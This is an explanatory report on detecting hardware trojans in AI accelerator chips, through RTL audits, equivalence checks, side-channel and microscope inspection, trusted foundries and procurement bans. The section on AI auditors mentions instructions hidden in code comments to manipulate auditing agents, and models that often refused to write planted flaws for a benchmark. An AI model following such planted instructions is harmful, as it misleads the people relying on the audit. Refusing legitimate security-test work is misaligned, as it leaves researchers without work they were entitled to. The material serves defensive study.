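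Graph networks also have trouble when a trojan's trigger and payload are far apart, because they combine information from nearby parts of the circuit. The two are usually close together in a small circuit, but a long chain of logic may separate them in a large one. Following the whole chain takes too much memory, and cutting the graph into pieces to save memory may break the chain. The public trojans are also familiar to detector builders, because people designed most of them by hand and the builders have tuned their tools on them for years. FANCI caught every Trust-Hub trojan, but DeTrust later defeated it.

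Attackers can also alter a circuit to fool a learned detector. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on graph networks that detect stolen circuit blocks. The attack used a language model to plan changes to the gates, and the altered circuits escaped detection in 90% of cases. Piracy detection is a different task, but trojan detectors that use graph networks may have the same weakness.

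### AI models as auditors

AI models can also do some of the work engineers find tedious, including proposing rules missing from the specification. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, survey tools that list what a design must protect, identify possible attacks, write tests and rules, and suggest fixes. They warn that engineers must confirm the models' output by simulation or formal proof.

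One case study used NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design, which is third-party IP that anyone can read. An automated workflow examined the module that passes configuration requests to the rest of the accelerator and found that the 50-bit request format has no field for the sender's identity or privileges. The workflow then wrote tests and ran them in simulation. The module forwarded 30 of the 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an address that no part of the accelerator uses.

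Hasan and colleagues do not call this a backdoor, or even necessarily a flaw, because the module may rely on another part of the chip to block unauthorised requests. A designer who bought the block would need to know if it does, since leaving out that outside check would open the chip to such requests without any malice from the supplier.

More recent models have found real flaws in hardware code. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that audits open-source roots of trust. One agent summarises the project's design, others read one file each, another rejects weak findings, and another tries to reproduce the rest in the project's own test system. Running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents examined 100 RTL files from the OpenTitan chip for about $146. They reported five previously unknown security flaws, all of which the project's maintainers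 confirmed.

The agents also miss many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security bugs from the firmware of another root of trust, Caliptra, all repaired after the models' training data ended. The agents found 10 of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the first agents had spotted 18, but the reviewers wrongly dismissed 8. Five scans of the same code produced 25 different findings, and 16 appeared in only one scan. A single scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a block is clean, and repeated scans with several models are better.

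A trojan planted by a malicious supplier would be harder to catch than a careless engineer's mistake. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code does not try to manipulate the agents, for example through instructions hidden in comments. A buyer could delete the comments, but the agents also rely on documents that explain which odd-looking code is intentional, and the supplier writes most of those documents for a bought-in block. The supplier could also run the same agents before delivery and rework the trojan until they reported nothing.

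Nobody appears to have published a test of frontier models on trojans planted in blocks of industrial size. MacDonald and colleagues considered building a set of planted flaws, but the models often refused to write them. A designer that uses these models must trust the company that runs them, because the agents send it the code. A designer that cannot share its supplier's RTL can instead run an open-weight model on its own computers.

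### The design software

The tools that turn RTL into a layout also come from outside suppliers, and the altered FINN program showed that a corrupted design tool can add a trojan.

A designer can check these tools more thoroughly than a block it buys, because it can compare their output with its own RTL. An equivalence checker is a program that tries to prove that two versions of a circuit behave identically for every input. If a corrupted tool added the comparison with K to an honest memory guard, the checker would find the tag for which the two versions differ. Zhang and colleagues also mention a method that checks an untrusted tool after each step of the conversion. Another program can compare the finished layout with the netlist.

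The result of an equivalence check depends on how engineers set it up. Popryho and colleagues used one to confirm that their trojan-like patterns left each design's normal behaviour unchanged, and they told the checker to assume that the trigger never fired. They also switched off the circuits used for factory testing. Designers commonly do the same when they compare RTL with a netlist, because the RTL usually lacks those circuits. A hidden function that works only in test mode could then pass the check, so the designer needs to check that mode separately.

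The equivalence checker could also be compromised. A designer can buy it from a different company than the one that supplied the conversion software, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. This is less reassuring to a Chinese designer worried about the US government, because two of the three main suppliers are American. Designers can read the code of open-source tools such as Yosys, which Xiao and colleagues used to turn RTL into gates, but these tools are less capable on the largest chips. An equivalence check also only shows that the tools preserved the RTL, including any trojan that an IP supplier had already put there.

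### What a careful designer can claim

For a block as small as the memory guard, a designer with readable RTL can prove that no sequence of inputs gives an unauthorized requester access, that the tag never affects the decision, and that the netlist behaves the same way as the RTL. These proofs hold even if the supplier is dishonest, provided the proof software is sound.

For a large block, such as a complete memory controller, the designer can list the rules it has proved the block follows and a longer set it has only tested in simulation. It can add that engineers and several AI models reviewed the code and resolved every suspicion they raised. These checks would make an ordinary trojan hard to hide, but they would not rule out one that breaks a rule nobody wrote down. The review would be weaker if the block came as a netlist. If it came as a layout, the designer's claims would apply only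 to the circuit it extracted from that layout. If the foundry inserted the block, the designer would have to rely on the supplier's word.

The designer can also make the chip less dependent on the block, for example by adding an AND gate after the memory guard so that access requires both the block's permission and the *owner* signal. The tag K would then have no effect. This works because the designer already has the *owner* signal and can repeat the decision with little extra circuitry. Repeating the work of an entire memory controller would be harder, and an outside gate would not stop a block from leaking data that it handles legitimately.

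The chip's customers have to take most of this on trust, because licence agreements usually forbid the designer to show a supplier's RTL to anyone else. A buyer in another country could read the list of proved rules but not rerun the proofs.

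## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

A chip designer can check a finished chip against its layout if the chip is small, the manufacturing process is fairly old and the designer is willing to destroy some samples. No one has publicly done this for an entire current AI accelerator. The layout shows which cell and wire belong at every point, but it is hard to see the silicon clearly enough to compare them.

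### Electrical fingerprints

The cheapest methods leave the chip intact and measure its side channels, usually power use or electromagnetic emission. A trojan's extra gates draw a little current even before the trojan is triggered. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) distinguishes this small effect on power use from the much larger change when the payload runs.

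Engineers typically run the same program on many chips and record each one. They then open a few, confirm under a microscope that they match the layout, and use those chips' recordings as the fingerprint of a clean chip. They examine more closely any other chip whose recordings fall outside the normal range.

Power use can naturally vary between clean chips by far more than a trojan adds. The trigger that Yang and colleagues built used at most half a microwatt. An H200 can use 700 watts, so a 1% difference between two clean ones would be 7 watts, or 14 million times the trigger's power. A probe held close to the chip helps by measuring a small area separately. But even if it isolated one ten-thousandth of the chip, that area would use about 140,000 times as much power as the trigger. Larger trojans, such as the bulkiest one in *HAMLOCK*, are easier to detect.

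Most electromagnetic methods need known-clean data that a buyer often can't get, according to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026). In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), Thummala, Winton and colleagues trained a neural network only on power recordings from untampered microcontrollers, so that it would flag anything unusual without having seen an attack. They propose it as a screening step between ordinary functional tests and laboratory inspection, which takes days to weeks per device. The training chips still have to be clean, because if a foundry had altered every chip, the network would learn the altered behaviour as normal. The study also used microcontrollers, which are far simpler than GPUs.

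### Opening the chip

Electron microscopes can show individual transistors, but only on an exposed surface, so engineers have to destroy the chip to use them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware, describe the usual steps:

1. Remove the package with acid or a milling machine.
2. Cut through one sample to measure the thickness of its layers.
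3. Etch, polish or grind away one layer at a time, keeping the surface flat.
4. Photograph each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles.
5. Use software to join the tiles, line up the layers and identify the gates and wires.

The equipment costs millions of dollars. Because a mistake in removing a layer is permanent, perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

A designer that has the layout can check a chip's gates by photographing one layer instead of a dozen or more. Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of gates from the foundry's library. Removing the silicon from the back of the chip exposes the lowest layer, where each type of cell has its own pattern of vias (small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots). Software can then check whether each cell in the photographs is the type that the layout specifies there. This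 method does not show changes to the wiring above.

### The red team and the blue team

The best public test of this shortcut is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a blind study that Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2023. Moos had designed four chips during his doctoral research and had them manufactured at process sizes from 90 to 28 nanometres (nm), so the group had both the chips and their layouts.

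The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos, as the red team, altered the design files. He made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four made the chip appear to contain an extra logic cell where the file showed only filler, the inactive cells that occupy gaps. The other six made one logic cell appear to have been replaced with another. The blue team photographed the chips and searched for mismatches without knowing what had changed or where. Its software found extra cells by looking for vias where the file showed filler, and replaced cells by comparing every cell with a sample of the type named in the file.

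| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area photographed | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

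The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. At a minute each, one person could review them all in about a working day. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The researchers expected better results with a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips.

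Changing the files instead of the chips was a fair substitute, because the software only looks for disagreement between the two. A trojan made of several replaced cells would be easier to catch than these single changes, since finding one of its cells is enough to raise suspicion. If each of five cells had an even chance of detection, as at 28 nm, all five would escape about 3% of the time. But this assumes that the attacker picks cells at random, as Moos did, whereas a skilled attacker would pick cells that look alike.

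### Cells that look the same

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*) re-examined the same photographs to see whether the misses came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to get a clean record of its vias, then found the type that each cell on the chip matched best.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. It also raised fewer false alarms about replaced cells at 28 nm (91 instead of 343) and at 90 nm (30 instead of 136). At 65 nm it raised more than 5,000, because it mistook bright blemishes in the photographs for vias.

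The same comparison found a problem that better photographs would not solve. In three of the four cell libraries, some cells with different functions had identical via patterns, and the 65 nm library had nearly identical pairs. The 28 nm library had five identical pairs. Most of the look-alikes were logical opposites, where one gave a 1 when the other gave a 0.

Dorschel and colleagues showed on paper, without manufacturing the altered design, that swapping two or three such cells could disable the privilege checks of a small processor. They acknowledge that this change would become obvious as soon as a program attempted a forbidden operation, so a functional test could catch it. A trojan that waited for a trigger would require altering many more cells.

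The remedy adds little area or power if the designer acts early. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software to avoid the nine cell types involved in the 28 nm pairs, which made the circuit 0.013% larger and increased its power use by 0.022%. A dishonest foundry could still insert one of those cells, but the swap would be visible because nothing else in the layout would look like it. This does not help existing chips, including the H200. The microscopy that Sugawara and colleagues used to see dopants could distinguish some of the look-alikes.

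### Below 28 nanometres

TSMC makes the H200's GPU in a process several generations newer than 28 nm. Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on opening chips made at 22 nm or below, and none dealt with gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, which entered production around 2022. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes.

That conclusion describes published research. According to the survey, practical use of these techniques is concentrated in national security and supply-chain work, and government laboratories have little reason to publish. Commercial firms such as TechInsights also open very recent chips, but identifying a chip's manufacturer from a few areas takes far less work than checking every cell.

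Software for tracing wires has improved. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted an image-recognition model from Meta using photographs of 48 wiring layers from 14 chips, which were made at sizes down to 20 nm. They counted wires that the software wrongly split, joined, missed or added. The error rate was 0.62% when the model had trained on other photographs of the same chips. A version trained on seven of the chips had an error rate of 5.53% on the other seven, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method that the researchers could reproduce.

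An accelerator has billions of wire segments, so even an error rate of 0.62% would mean more than six million errors per billion segments. A designer could resolve many of them by checking the layout, but someone without it would have to decide from the photographs alone.

### Infrared light and X-rays

Silicon is transparent to infrared light just beyond the visible range, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some of that light. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang (2023) describes a way to inspect chips using this light. He removes the infrared filter from a digital camera, shines an infrared lamp on the back of a chip, and photographs the light reflected by the lowest layers of metal. The chip can stay on its circuit board, but the method works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed, as many now do. The buyer of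 an H200 could reach the back of its GPU by removing the cooler.

The images show features down to about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). In an H200, each pixel of Huang's sharpest image would cover more than a hundred transistors, so a single-gate trojan would be invisible. Larger structures are clear, and Huang estimates that the method can measure a block of memory to within a few rows or columns even on chips made below 10 nm. According to a post on his blog, bunniestudios, this rules out hidden memory blocks, which software would have little chance of finding by searching through addresses.

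Huang proposes combining the photographs with a self-test. Chips can check their own circuits and report a checksum, but a trojan could contain extra gates that supply the right answer. A designer could make the test depend on so much of the chip's internal state that any circuit able to fake the answer would be large enough to show up in infrared. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nm; smaller processes would need more. The designer has to build the test into the chip, and the user has to trust the designer or be able to read the design. Huang recommends the method mainly for open-source chips.

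The equipment is within reach of hobbyists. Huang has since automated it, and bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* describes a machine that scans a whole chip after the user points it to three of the corners. Huang argues that widespread inspection would discourage attackers even if it were imperfect, because a trojan is expensive to plant and anyone might find it.

X-rays can pass through a whole package, but laboratory machines cannot resolve transistors. Commercial machines resolve details of about 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), which describes an experimental machine that can show features of 160 nm. That resolution is enough to show the coarser wiring, and an added chip inside a package would be plainly visible.

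The sharpest X-ray images come from ptychography, in which researchers move the sample in tiny steps through an X-ray beam and record the pattern of scattered rays at each step. The areas the beam hits at neighbouring steps overlap, which gives a computer enough information to reconstruct the structure without a lens. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that a Swiss-led team reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024 on a piece of a commercial chip. That is fine enough to show the transistors in a modern chip.

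Setting the record damaged the chip, however, because the researchers used an ion beam to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), and an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut that to one hour. A related technique can examine a flat chip without cutting a piece out, and has imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. Both techniques need a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Huang points out that the owner must also send the chip to the synchrotron and back, which gives a dishonest courier two more opportunities to swap it.

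### The same methods on an H200

The GPU in an H200 measures about 814 mm², roughly 850 times the area that the Bochum researchers photographed on their 28 nm chip. At their pace, one microscope running continuously would take about three and a half years to photograph the lowest layer. The H200's transistors are also smaller, and if the microscope needed pixels half as wide, the job would take four times as long, or about 14 years. These estimates exclude the GPU's wiring, which has more than a dozen layers.

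These figures overstate the difficulty for a well-funded laboratory. Some microscopes scan with dozens of beams at once, and several laboratories could each open one chip and photograph a different part. Sharing the work assumes that the chips are identical, which is part of what the inspection is supposed to establish.

There would also be more false alarms. If an H200 has five billion standard cells, which is a rough guess, the blue team's error rate at 28 nm would produce about 1.2 million false alarms. Photographing a second chip would remove most false alarms caused by dust, because dust rarely lands in the same place twice, while a change to the foundry's masks appears on every chip.

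| Method | What it shows | Does the chip survive? | Cost | On an H200's GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and electromagnetic fingerprints | Unusual electrical activity | Yes | Low | Can miss small trojans |
| Electron microscope | Cells and wires | No | Millions of dollars in equipment | Years of microscope time for one layer |
| Infrared photographs | Memory blocks and other large structures | Yes | A modified camera and a lamp | Practical, but only for large changes |
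| X-ray ptychography at 4 nm | Transistors and wires in three dimensions | No, for the 2024 record | Time at a synchrotron | About 4,700 years at one hour per sample |

The last figure assumes cutting the GPU into about 41 million pieces, each as small as the one in the record. Researchers would never do this, but the figure shows how far the highest-resolution method is from covering a whole chip.

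Besides the GPU, an H200 has six stacks of memory, each with eight memory chips on top of a control chip, for a total of 54 more chips. Nvidia does not have their layouts, so only the memory makers could check these chips against a design.

A designer could still check the parts that matter most. At the Bochum pace, photographing one square millimetre around the root of trust would take about a day and a half, or six days with the finer pixels. An attacker who expected this could put the trojan's trigger elsewhere, but the payload would still have to connect to the protected circuit, where the designer could look for an extra wire. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with cheaper precautions, such as protecting the layout file from tampering on its way to the foundry, and using microscopes only where the stakes justify the expense.

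### How many chips to test

Since the most revealing inspections destroy the chip, a designer or buyer can apply them only to a sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the chips in a large batch is altered, and that the inspection always recognises an altered chip. If an inspector picks *n* chips at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of catching at least one altered chip, the inspector needs enough chips to bring that chance down to 5%:

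- 29 chips if one in ten is altered
- 299 if one in a hundred is altered
- 2,995 if one in a thousand is altered

At an assumed price of $30,000 per GPU, destroying 299 would cost about $9 million and destroying 2,995 about $90 million. Microscope time would be a bigger obstacle, because photographing just the lowest layer of 299 H200s would take more than a thousand years on one microscope at the Bochum pace. An inspector who recognises only half the altered chips would need a sample of 598 instead of 299.

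The calculation matters only if some chips are altered and others are clean. A foundry prints every chip of a given design from the same set of masks, so a change to the masks affects all of them, and a perfect inspection of one chip would find it. To alter only some chips, the foundry would need a second set of masks, which for an advanced process costs millions of dollars, enough to deter a criminal but probably not a state.

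A state that wanted to spy on one customer would have good reason to pay to alter only that customer's chips. Suppose 1,000 of the 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong were altered, all in one company's order. If Nvidia opened 299 chips picked at random from the whole stock, it would have about a 39% chance of finding an altered one. If it sampled only other customers' orders, it would find none, however many chips it opened.

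The customer who received the altered order would need to open only one chip. Sampling therefore works best when customers test each shipment they receive separately. The attacker could respond by altering fewer chips. If only eight of the 1,000 were altered, enough for one server, the customer would have to destroy 312 to be 95% sure of finding an altered one.

### A buyer without the layout

The customer is in the best position to take samples but has no layout to compare them with. A customer who trusts the designer can send a few chips back for inspection. A customer who suspects the designer, or the designer's government, can only compare chips with one another unless the seller discloses the layout.

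Comparing chips with each other can work well when an attacker has altered only part of the supply. The buyer could first measure the power use of every chip in a shipment without damaging them, and sort the chips into groups that behave alike. It could then open one or two from each group, photograph them and compare the images. This would require opening far fewer chips than random sampling if the trojan noticeably affected power use, but would be no better if the trojan was as small as the one Yang and colleagues built.

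Chips can differ for legitimate reasons. Designers don't always announce the mistakes they fix in later versions. They also permanently switch off faulty sections of large GPUs, and the faulty sections vary from chip to chip. A buyer without the layout would have to work out whether a difference came from one of these practices or from a trojan.

A buyer can look for a trojan added only to its own chips by comparing them with chips that came by other routes, as it can for goods altered in transit. Chinese buyers could do this with the H200 but hardly with the H20, which few buyers outside China have. If every chip has the same hidden function, comparing them won't reveal it. The buyer would have to recover the whole circuit from photographs and then work out what billions of gates are for.

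## Does a trusted foundry solve the problem?

Inspecting a finished accelerator is so hard that a government may prefer to control the factory instead. A trusted foundry is a chip factory that a government has accredited to make chips for its sensitive systems. The US programme dates from 2004 and gives the Pentagon some protection against tampering during manufacture, but its accredited factories have never made chips as advanced as the H200. China's effort to replace foreign AI chips with its own relies on the same idea. Neither approach helps a buyer who distrusts the government that controls the factory.

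### IBM's factories and their new owner

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Pentagon and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program the next year. An NSA office managed a contract with IBM, then the only US-based company that could make advanced chips in the secure conditions the agencies wanted.

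The programme later added companies with older technology. By August 2014 it had 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM, according to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only 15 of them could manufacture chips, and none could match IBM's most advanced processes. Industry officials told the auditors that government programmes had barely used these suppliers. The auditors counted anything made at 90 nm or smaller as "leading-edge", a generous standard when Intel was already selling 14 nm processors.

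In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund. The business was losing so much money that IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. The deal closed in July 2015 after US regulators approved it. The Pentagon now depended on a foreign-owned company, and GAO found no near-term alternative. GAO also said the Pentagon's strategy had dealt with malicious changes and leaked secrets but not with the risk of relying on one supplier. Ten years earlier, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the Pentagon to plan ahead for its chip supply.

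GlobalFoundries kept the military work but stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*, no accredited foundry could then make the most advanced chips; an industry and government working group had already warned that this gap could "precipitate a crisis" for the Pentagon. GlobalFoundries also sold IBM's former factory in East Fishkill, New York, to another chip maker. In 2023 the Pentagon gave the company's factory in Malta, New York, its highest security rating, covering a 12 nm process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). The company also has an accredited factory in Burlington, Vermont.

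The U.S. government's current contract with GlobalFoundries is worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years and is the third ten-year contract in a row, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. That averages at most about $310 million a year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China brought in nearly eight times as much in a single quarter of 2026. The government is too small a customer to persuade a foundry to build a newer process.

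The 12 nm process could not produce anything like an H200. It fits at most about 37 million transistors per square millimetre, so the H200's 80 billion would need about 2,200 mm², more than two and a half times the largest area a factory can normally print as one chip. The GPU would have to be split into at least three chips, which would use much more power.

### What accreditation checks

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits trusted suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* describes trust as confidence that comes from assessing "the integrity of the people and processes" that design, make and distribute a chip. A supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff. It must record who handles the chips, prevent tampering, and protect the chips from reverse engineering. DMEA also expects it to supply chips reliably.

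The name "trusted foundry" is misleading, as a Potomac Institute paper points out, because the programme covers more than factories. DMEA also accredits companies that design chips, make masks, or package and test chips. IBM has since returned to the list of accredited suppliers, this time for embedded security services. Government customers can also use a library of standard circuit blocks, which reduces their need to license blocks from unknown suppliers.

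Accreditation assesses the people and procedures that produce a chip, and the chip itself may never be examined under a microscope. This helps against a criminal or foreign agent who would struggle to get a job at the factory, but less against a cleared employee who changes sides. Edward Snowden, for example, had a security clearance when he copied the NSA's files.

The rule requiring accredited suppliers is also narrow, covering only chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use. An H200 is an ordinary commercial product, so the rule does not stop the US military from using H200s made in Taiwan. The Pentagon's AI systems could therefore run on chips from a factory outside the programme, even while its radios use accredited ones.

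### Evidence about each chip

Around 2020, Pentagon research officials began to argue for "zero trust", an approach borrowed from network security in which nobody assumes a supplier is honest. The military would buy from the best commercial factories and demand evidence that each product was sound. This evidence might include proofs that the netlist matches the RTL, records of every mask and wafer, electrical measurements, and photographs of opened samples. The resulting programme is called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance.

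Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors can afford their own leading-edge factories to make small numbers of many different chips, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). The study also found that leading chip companies sometimes actively avoid defence work, and that the Pentagon still lacked a comprehensive approach.

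The assurance is harder to quantify. Suppose a foundry's trojans would escape power measurements 50% of the time, sampled microscope images 40% of the time, and the factory's own monitoring 30% of the time. If the three checks fail independently, only 6% of trojans escape them all. But an attacker who knows about the checks would look for a change that avoids all three, and the escape rate could then be close to 100%.

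Even if the 6% figure were reliable, it would only be the chance that a trojan escapes detection. To work out the chance that a chip contains one, the Pentagon would also need to know how often anyone tries to insert a trojan, and there is no public case of a commercial foundry doing so. The Pentagon can still use the evidence to rank products by risk, which may be all that a procurement office needs.

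Some of the evidence comes from the factory, so the buyer must still trust whoever recorded it. Perhaps for this reason, the Pentagon has kept both approaches. A Department of Defense instruction assigns one office to develop "evidence-based assurance" and another to maintain access to trusted suppliers. A 2022 presentation published by NDIA, a defence industry association, recommended combining accredited suppliers with zero-trust principles. Congress ordered an independent review of quantifiable assurance, and the review's 27 experts kept the Trusted Foundry as one of three recommended strategies, according to Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023).

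### Intel's programmes

The Pentagon has also paid Intel to make its newest manufacturing process available to defence customers. The first programme, RAMP-C (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial), began in 2021. It funded design tools, circuit blocks and test chips for Intel's 18A process, which is several generations ahead of GlobalFoundries' 12 nm. Intel announced in July 2026 that it had completed the programme, after helping defence companies make and test early prototypes.

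Its successor, Secure Enclave, is meant to move these designs into production. In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it, which later counted towards the state's stake in the company. A separate cleanroom for military chips would have been the safest arrangement, but those chips bring in only 1% to 2% of revenue for a foundry like Intel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave*, the company appears to have chosen another way to meet the security standards. If so, the military chips share at least some equipment with commercial products, and their safety depends on access controls and records as well as physical barriers.

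Nvidia joined RAMP-C and later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares. The agreement between them covers Intel processors made for Nvidia and personal-computer chips that include Nvidia graphics, but it includes no commitment to manufacture Nvidia's chips at Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*. TSMC made Intel's own Gaudi 3 accelerator, launched in 2024. No one has publicly announced that Secure Enclave will make an AI accelerator, although 18A would be advanced enough for one.

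### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's factories near Phoenix make AI accelerators. They began volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell GPU wafer made there. The main gain for an American buyer is security of supply, because a blockade of Taiwan would not stop production there. US police and courts can also directly investigate a suspected saboteur at the factories.

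The risk of tampering changes less. TSMC still receives the complete layout and prepares it for manufacture, and it is still a Taiwanese company with engineers and computer systems in both Taiwan and Arizona. Not everyone who handles a GPU in its commercial work in Arizona needs a US security clearance.

Packaging has also lagged. In 2025 advanced wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, which joins the GPU to its memory. Nvidia plans to use Amkor and SPIL for packaging in Arizona, but Amkor said in October 2025 that its new plant there would not start production until early 2028. Until such plants open, a GPU fabricated in Arizona may cross the Pacific twice before it reaches an American data centre.

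The US government has made only limited efforts to close this gap. GAO reported in 2026 that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its advanced packaging programme. The Pentagon has funded a packaging site run by SkyWater in Florida through a five-year contract worth up to $190 million, and DMEA has accredited the site, according to Defense and Munitions. That money would pay for little of the capacity needed to package GPUs in the numbers Nvidia sells.

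| | Most advanced process | Status in late 2026 | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry at GlobalFoundries | 12 nm | Ten-year contract in force | Process too old for anything like an H200 |
| RAMP-C at Intel | 18A | Completed | Nvidia took part, but only in a prototype programme |
| Secure Enclave at Intel | 18A | Moving to production | None announced |
| TSMC in Arizona | 4 nm in 2025 | Commercial production | Nvidia GPUs, with no requirement for cleared staff |

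### Bans on Chinese chips

A government can also refuse to buy from factories it distrusts. Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or from the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Commerce or Defense secretary can add other companies that are owned by, controlled by or otherwise connected to the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A second prohibition covers critical systems and would, for example, stop an agency from buying a ground station that controls a drone containing a banned chip, even if the agency did not buy the drone.

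The law gave officials until December 23, 2025 to write the detailed rules, according to Mondaq's *(Don't) Let The Chips Fall Where They May* (2024), but they missed the deadline. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing rules, published a proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), in February 2026, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027. Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt for another year, and agencies may keep their old equipment and buy spare parts for it.

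The proposal justifies the ban by pointing to the many opportunities to introduce hardware backdoors during production, and says they are much harder to deal with once a chip is inside a finished product. A company selling to the government must make a "reasonable inquiry" and certify the result. The inquiry can consist of asking suppliers questions and searching their websites, and nobody has to open a chip. If the company later discovers or suspects a banned chip, it must report this within 72 hours, although the law would have allowed up to 60 days.

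Companies that report honestly are mostly protected from lawsuits, which is sensible because a supplier that feared punishment would have a reason not to look for problems. But the rule screens chips only by manufacturer, so it would exclude a harmless memory chip from CXMT and admit a compromised one from an unlisted company. The proposal contains no findings about individual products, so it supports a judgement about risk but is not evidence that these three companies have altered anything.

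Few American agencies would have bought Chinese AI accelerators anyway. The ban would matter more for the many small chips on a server's circuit boards, where a supplier could use a Chinese part without the buyer noticing. The ban is narrower than the earlier US ban on Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, because contractors may still use the banned chips in work unrelated to the government, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*.

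Congress is also considering new limits on the military's chip purchases in the 2027 defence bill, which is expected to carry the Chip Security Act as well. The version the House passed in July would bar the Pentagon from buying non-commercial silicon carbide chips made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*. These chips control electric power and do not run AI models. A House committee amendment would add semiconductors to a programme that monitors risks in defence supply chains, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a study of the Pentagon's electronics needs.

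### China's home-made accelerators

China has gone further than the United States with AI chips because it depends more on foreign ones. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that Beijing had required new data centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The Financial Times reported the next month that the government had added AI processors from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon to its list of approved suppliers for public bodies.

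The list serves a similar purpose to DMEA's. Both governments want the factories and companies behind their most important computers to be within reach of their own police and courts. The National Academies study argued that whoever controls AI technology and its supply chain would have a large advantage in a future war. The study was describing the Pentagon's problem, but a Chinese planner could use the same argument to justify buying from Huawei.

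This policy leaves China with less computing power. US export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of SMIC's factories, so the chips it makes for Huawei have fewer transistors in the same area. Under plans Huawei published in September 2025, its Ascend 950 would do about one quadrillion 8-bit calculations per second. Nvidia's H200, an older chip, can do about twice as many, and Nvidia's newer generations are much faster still.

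Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 accelerators had about 1.7 times the computing power of a leading Nvidia system with 72 GPUs but used nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much per calculation. A data centre using Huawei's system would therefore need about 230 megawatts to match an Nvidia one that uses 100. At an assumed 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost about $68 million a year, which is small compared with the several billion dollars the Nvidia hardware would cost.

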